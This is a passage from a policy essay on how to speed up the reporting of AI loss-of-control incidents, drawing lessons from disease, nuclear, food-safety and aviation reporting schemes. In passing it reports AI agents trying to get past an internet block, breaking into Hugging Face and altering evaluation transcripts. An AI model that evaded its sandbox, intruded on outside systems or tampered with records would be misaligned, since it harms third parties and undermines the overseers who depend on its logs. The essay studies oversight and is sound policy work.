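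The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. None of this supports a k of 10 today, but OpenAI's result shows how quickly the share of automated work can change.

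The k × d formula measures progress, not harm. Three hundred days of progress on translation, for example, would hurt nobody. Delay does the most harm when the danger comes from the research itself, because each day then makes the system harder to control.

The same multiplication also means that a company loses more by raising an alarm. If it stops alone for 30 days at k = 10, it falls behind its rivals by 300 days of research at today's pace. Faster research therefore gives the public more reason to want an early warning and the company more reason to delay it.

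### Who gains from an early alarm?

Some people would benefit from an alarm. A developer that has fallen behind would gain if regulators froze the leader's work, and it could present its complaint as concern for safety. That concern might be sincere. Regulators would have to judge the evidence on its merits, which is difficult when the leader holds most of it.

Politicians can also gain from declaring an AI emergency. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect, because the power to declare an emergency belongs to the president, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since September. But *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that his side had just won control of Congress and that he plans to bring the bill back in January. *Bernie Sanders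 to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a political playbook built around human survival. The audience for it is large, since about two in three Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (cited by Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

Sanders can benefit electorally and still be sincere. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He was also in an easier position than any official with the power to act, because a senator's speech can't shut down a data centre and nobody will blame him if shares fall.

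Governments may want an emergency because it gives them control. Trump's executive order on AI of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary testing system. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

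This is the best recent evidence that a government will act early against an AI company. The administration stopped two leading products for 19 days despite the cost to an American company in a race with China. But it did so without declaring an emergency, and officials who can get what they want quietly have less reason to declare one publicly. Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether the action was premature, because they cannot compare the government's decisions with its rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it.

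Mengesha warns that false alarms create pressure to relax standards, so a mistaken declaration in 2027 might delay a correct one in 2028. Emergency powers are also open to abuse. Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that Congress should limit them. Limits would make it harder for a president to declare an emergency on a pretext, but could also slow the response to a real one.

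### Is a premature declaration as likely as a late one?

Past disasters are a biased guide to this question because inquiries focus on cases where officials waited and people died. An alarm that comes to nothing leaves much less to investigate. India's 1994 plague announcement is one of the few hurried alarms that researchers have studied closely.

For loss of control and runaway research, delay looks considerably more likely, because the people who would know earliest work for companies that have strong reasons to wait. Those who would gain from an early alarm mostly lack either the evidence or the power to declare. Sanders, for example, lacks both the company's records and the president's authority. After a mass attack that killed hundreds of people, however, a leader would have strong reason to declare quickly, and would be tempted to blame AI before anyone had established its part in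 the attack.

The president is the main exception, since one person can both declare an emergency and gain power from it. A premature declaration would most likely come from the president, and it could target a company the administration disliked or a danger the public wanted action on. Declaring one emergency too early wouldn't necessarily make the government less likely to declare another too late. It could be using emergency powers against one developer while another, which had lost control of a model, was still deciding whether the incident was significant enough to report.

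## What has made officials and companies speak sooner?

A developer that has lost control of an AI model faces much the same choice as the short-sighted, indifferent government in Laxminarayan and Malani's model of outbreak reporting. With the numbers used earlier, that government is 1.1 better off staying silent. Strong enough suspicion from outsiders would lead it to report, as would a payment of at least 1.1. A fine for silence could also work, but if only one in ten hidden outbreaks is discovered, the fine has to be at least 11, more than five times the trade loss of 2. Fines on that scale are rare. The law capped GM's fine for its late recall at $35 million.

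### Detection from outside

By the 1990s the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO could use only information that governments gave it. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how these limits affected the response to SARS. WHO's monitoring network picked up signs of an outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002, but the Chinese government dismissed a request for details, and WHO could not warn other members without China's consent. The first global alert came on 12 March 2003.

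WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) describes the deadlines. A government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and 24 more to notify WHO if it might be an international emergency. WHO can also act on news reports or doctors' emails, and a government asked to verify them must do so within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO can tell other countries anyway. The regulations don't fine governments for staying silent, but these powers give them less reason to do so.

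Official reports seem to have caught up with unofficial ones. In *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting*, Bahk, Scales and colleagues (2015) studied 111 outbreaks from the second half of 2012 and found that official sources lagged unofficial ones by a median of 1.26 days. Earlier studies, covering various periods between 1996 and 2009, had found lags of 16, 10 and 4 days. This comparison overstates the regulations' effect, because some of the earlier studies timed WHO outbreak notices, while Bahk and colleagues counted any government web page or social media post, and only included governments that published online in a suitable format.

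A short lag between unofficial and official reports can also mean that both were late. ProMED-mail, the unofficial email service, carried news of SARS one day before WHO did, about three months after the outbreak began. This measure therefore counts one of the best-known concealments in public health as a one-day delay. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found longer lags in freer countries. This is probably because newspapers there reported outbreaks sooner. Where the press is not free, the official report may come first because no one else has published one.

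Ge avoids this problem by counting reports instead of timing them. Ge uses WHO's published outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and measures each country's political distance from the United States by its votes at the United Nations. After the reform, countries further from the United States reported more. Each extra unit of distance was associated with a rise of roughly 8% to 38%, depending on the statistical controls. Distance from China or Russia was not associated with a similar rise. Ge argues that countries with few Western friends expect travel bans and little help, so they had the most to gain from hiding outbreaks before WHO could expose them.

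WHO's new freedom to publish could alone have raised the number of notices, but the result held when Ge dropped those with no sign of government cooperation. This is decent evidence that the threat of exposure makes governments more open, although it doesn't show that any of them reported faster. Ge's model also implies that this openness harms isolated countries, because they now face strong bans and still get little help.

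The COVID-19 outbreak showed the value and limits of outside detection. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China to verify public reports of pneumonia in Wuhan. China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow but far more quickly than in 2003. But WHO could ask only about information that had leaked, and none had leaked about the patients whom hospitals were not reporting.

Further amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations, and set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance. That money may help countries that lack the capacity to report. The amendments do much less to persuade governments that are able to report but reluctant to, since they contain no penalty for reporting late. Negotiators had discussed an intermediate alert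 below the full emergency, which would probably have been easier to declare early, but they left it out. The United States rejected the amendments.

### The duty to notify after Chernobyl

Governments drew up the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety there, a country must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country that may be affected. The notifying country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any information its neighbours need to protect themselves. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty.

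Countries have reported nuclear accidents when they had no hope of hiding them. Japan, for example, told the IAEA about Fukushima on the first day. In autumn 2017, however, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, and no country has admitted to releasing it. French scientists traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, and later research pointed to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility.

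The radiation doses in Europe were harmless, so Russia could arguably have claimed that it had no duty to notify other countries even if the material was its own. The case does not fit well with the theory that suspicion produces honesty. Outsiders were very suspicious, but they imposed no sanctions, so Russia's denial did it almost no harm. A country can also easily evade a duty to notify if it controls the monitoring instruments. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed at least five people, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data to an international monitoring network.

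### Separating food safety from farming

Britain's Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from MAFF in April 2000, has no duty to promote farming. It reports to Parliament through health ministers and can publish the advice it gives to government. The power to publish probably matters more than the separation from farming, because a minister who called beef "perfectly safe" against the agency's advice could expect the public to read that advice.

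In February 2005 the agency told shops to withdraw hundreds of products containing Sudan I, an illegal dye, although it thought the risk was very small and the recall cost the industry heavily. MAFF probably wouldn't have done this in 1990. But after learning about the dye, the agency spent 11 days tracing the products before it announced the recall, which critics thought was too long. An independent agency can also fail to test for a problem. In 2013 Irish tests revealed horsemeat in burgers on sale in Britain. These are only two episodes, and nobody can know how a different ministry would have handled BSE.

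The United States has not separated the two roles for AI. According to Hoefer, the White House task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing its incident reporting process. Michael's department uses the companies' models, so it has its own reasons to want those models to stay in service.

### Immunity for pilots, protection for staff

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington because its crew had misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

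The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then offered immunity to pilots who reported their mistakes, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead and removing the names. Today a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. NASA has received more than two million reports.

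Aviation has become much safer since then, but better engines, radar and training also contributed, and a count of voluntary reports leaves out the near misses nobody reported. The change of recipient is better evidence, because the FAA's promise of immunity was not enough until reports went to a body with no power to punish. The immunity also excludes accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI would cover a report of an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment, but perhaps not of one that broke into Hugging Face.

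Employees who report on their employers get less protection. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that most whistleblowers whose names became public lost their jobs or left under pressure. It also found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in American health care, where they can claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but this suggests that a reward persuades people to report when protection alone does not.

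*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protection for AI staff and legal protection for outside evaluators. California's SB 53 now forbids companies from punishing safety staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger, but it offers no reward for doing so. The law does not clearly cover conversations with METR, such as the ones in dispute at OpenAI, because METR is a private organisation.

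### Paying for early reports

Compensation is the most direct way to make reporting worthwhile, and the subsidised meningitis vaccine described earlier is fairly good evidence that it works. Broberg (2020), in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, argues for rewarding the poorest countries that comply. These countries bear the cost of detecting and containing an outbreak, while others get most of the benefit.

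Broberg concedes that this would be expensive. Ge reports that WHO can spend only about a fifth of its roughly $6 billion budget, or $1.2 billion, at its own discretion. Covering Peru's estimated trade losses from cholera in 1991 would use up nearly two-thirds of that, and India's losses from plague in 1994 would exceed it. Donors may also resent paying a government to do what it has already promised, and a generous scheme would attract exaggerated claims.

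The World Bank's attempt at pandemic insurance, launched in 2017, shows how caution about false claims can defeat the purpose of insurance. To prevent payouts for small outbreaks, its designers required that a disease kill a certain number of people and spread to a second country, so a country that stopped an outbreak early would have received nothing. The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people without triggering the insurance, because too few died abroad. The insurance paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the disease had reached most of the world.

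*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a version for AI companies that would cost the public little. A developer that joins a reporting scheme would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as it takes part in good faith. But the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a company about to sell shares, and a company that expected to hide something could decline to join.

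### Fixed triggers and how people evade them

Setting a trigger in advance leaves officials with less discretion, and so with less of the blame for raising the alarm. At Fukushima, the list of emergency events set by law led to a declaration within hours. But when readings passed TEPCO's own threshold for "core melt", staff reported the percentages of core damage to the authorities and did not use the term.

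Officials and companies can evade a trigger by omitting or changing the label, as GM's engineers did when they wrote that a part "does not perform to design". They can also define the trigger so narrowly that awkward cases fall outside it, as happened with Wuhan's patients who had never visited the market. Not measuring at all is the hardest evasion to catch. Flint's failure to test the right homes had that effect, though no one has shown that officials planned it.

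The revised health regulations are meant to prevent evasion by combining a fixed list with a general test. Officials must report even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza, regardless of their own judgment. For anything else, they ask how serious and unusual the event is and whether it could spread abroad or lead to trade restrictions. Baker and Fidler describe a trial in which British investigators applied a draft of this test to 30 events from 2003. Twelve met the test, including every event the investigators considered a potential international emergency. But the investigators had nothing to lose from the answer, while a health director might, for example in the week before a political congress.

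A similar combination would suit AI. A fixed list could include an agent reaching the internet when its operator has blocked access, or taking administrator-level control of a server. A company can confirm either from logs without deciding whether the event was "significant". The deadline should run from the first alert, because a company can put off reaching a conclusion. Even a good list will become outdated, and Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to change what they measure as well as the number they set.

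### What would have changed in 2026?

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations. Most correspond to something that went wrong that summer.

| GovAI's proposal | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An OpenAI agent tried and failed to get past its internet block on 8 May |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | OpenAI mainly blamed a research model that it never meant to release |
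| Require independent investigation of serious cases | METR's agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its repair plans |
| Make agents easier to trace to their operators | Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before the public learned whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data companies must keep | Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated |
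| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia |
| Require repair plans and check them | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were online again by the next day |

Reporting near misses would probably do the most to speed up warnings, because a company risks less by reporting one. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts every event that could have caused harm as a near miss, and under that definition billions of agent runs could produce more reports than a regulator can handle. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, accordingly treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices facing California.

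The federal government has moved towards safe harbours too. In October 2026, Stan reported that its task force had told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But at a meeting on 12 November, officials discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says this leniency lasts 12 months and is tied to voluntary reporting, but it is a software vendor's news post and a weak source.

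That condition is essential. If regulators are lenient with every company whose agents break into something, a company that hides a break-in also has less to fear from discovery, so it may have no more reason to report than before. A safe harbour should protect only those that report promptly, as NASA's scheme does with its ten-day limit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders see internal evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works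 within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

A manager who knows that METR can read the logs has less reason to hope an incident will stay secret. But METR can only publish, and only while the company keeps inviting it, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to act. The right to request a delay also suits emergencies poorly, because a few weeks' delay may be the entire problem.

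Redactions can matter even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusion. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, examples withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Readers learned that METR was worried but could not check why. An agreement that let evaluators take confidential details straight to a regulator, without the company's consent, would solve much of this problem, because the regulator could act on the details without their being published.

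### Can candid reports be kept out of court?

Company lawyers object that a frank report helps people who later sue the company. GM trained its engineers to avoid plain words for this reason. A reporting law could make matters worse if companies responded by investigating less or writing more vaguely.

The criminal risk is smaller than it looks. Fischer and Presta point out that America's main computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Lawsuits and regulators are the greater threat, and legislators have addressed both before. A 2022 law that requires reports of cyberattacks against critical infrastructure bars courts from admitting those reports, or drafts prepared solely for them, as evidence. In suits for damages over a crash, American courts likewise can't admit the National Transportation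 Safety Board's conclusions about it.

Victims' lawyers reply that keeping companies' reports to regulators out of court lets them hide the truth. The usual answer is to protect the report but not the facts in it. A court that can't read OpenAI's letter to a regulator could still order the company to hand over the agent's logs, if it was required to keep them. Being candid is still risky for a company, since regulators can use its report to decide where to look. But silence can also end in court, as it did for Sullivan, whose non-disclosure agreement with the hackers who breached Uber helped to convict him.
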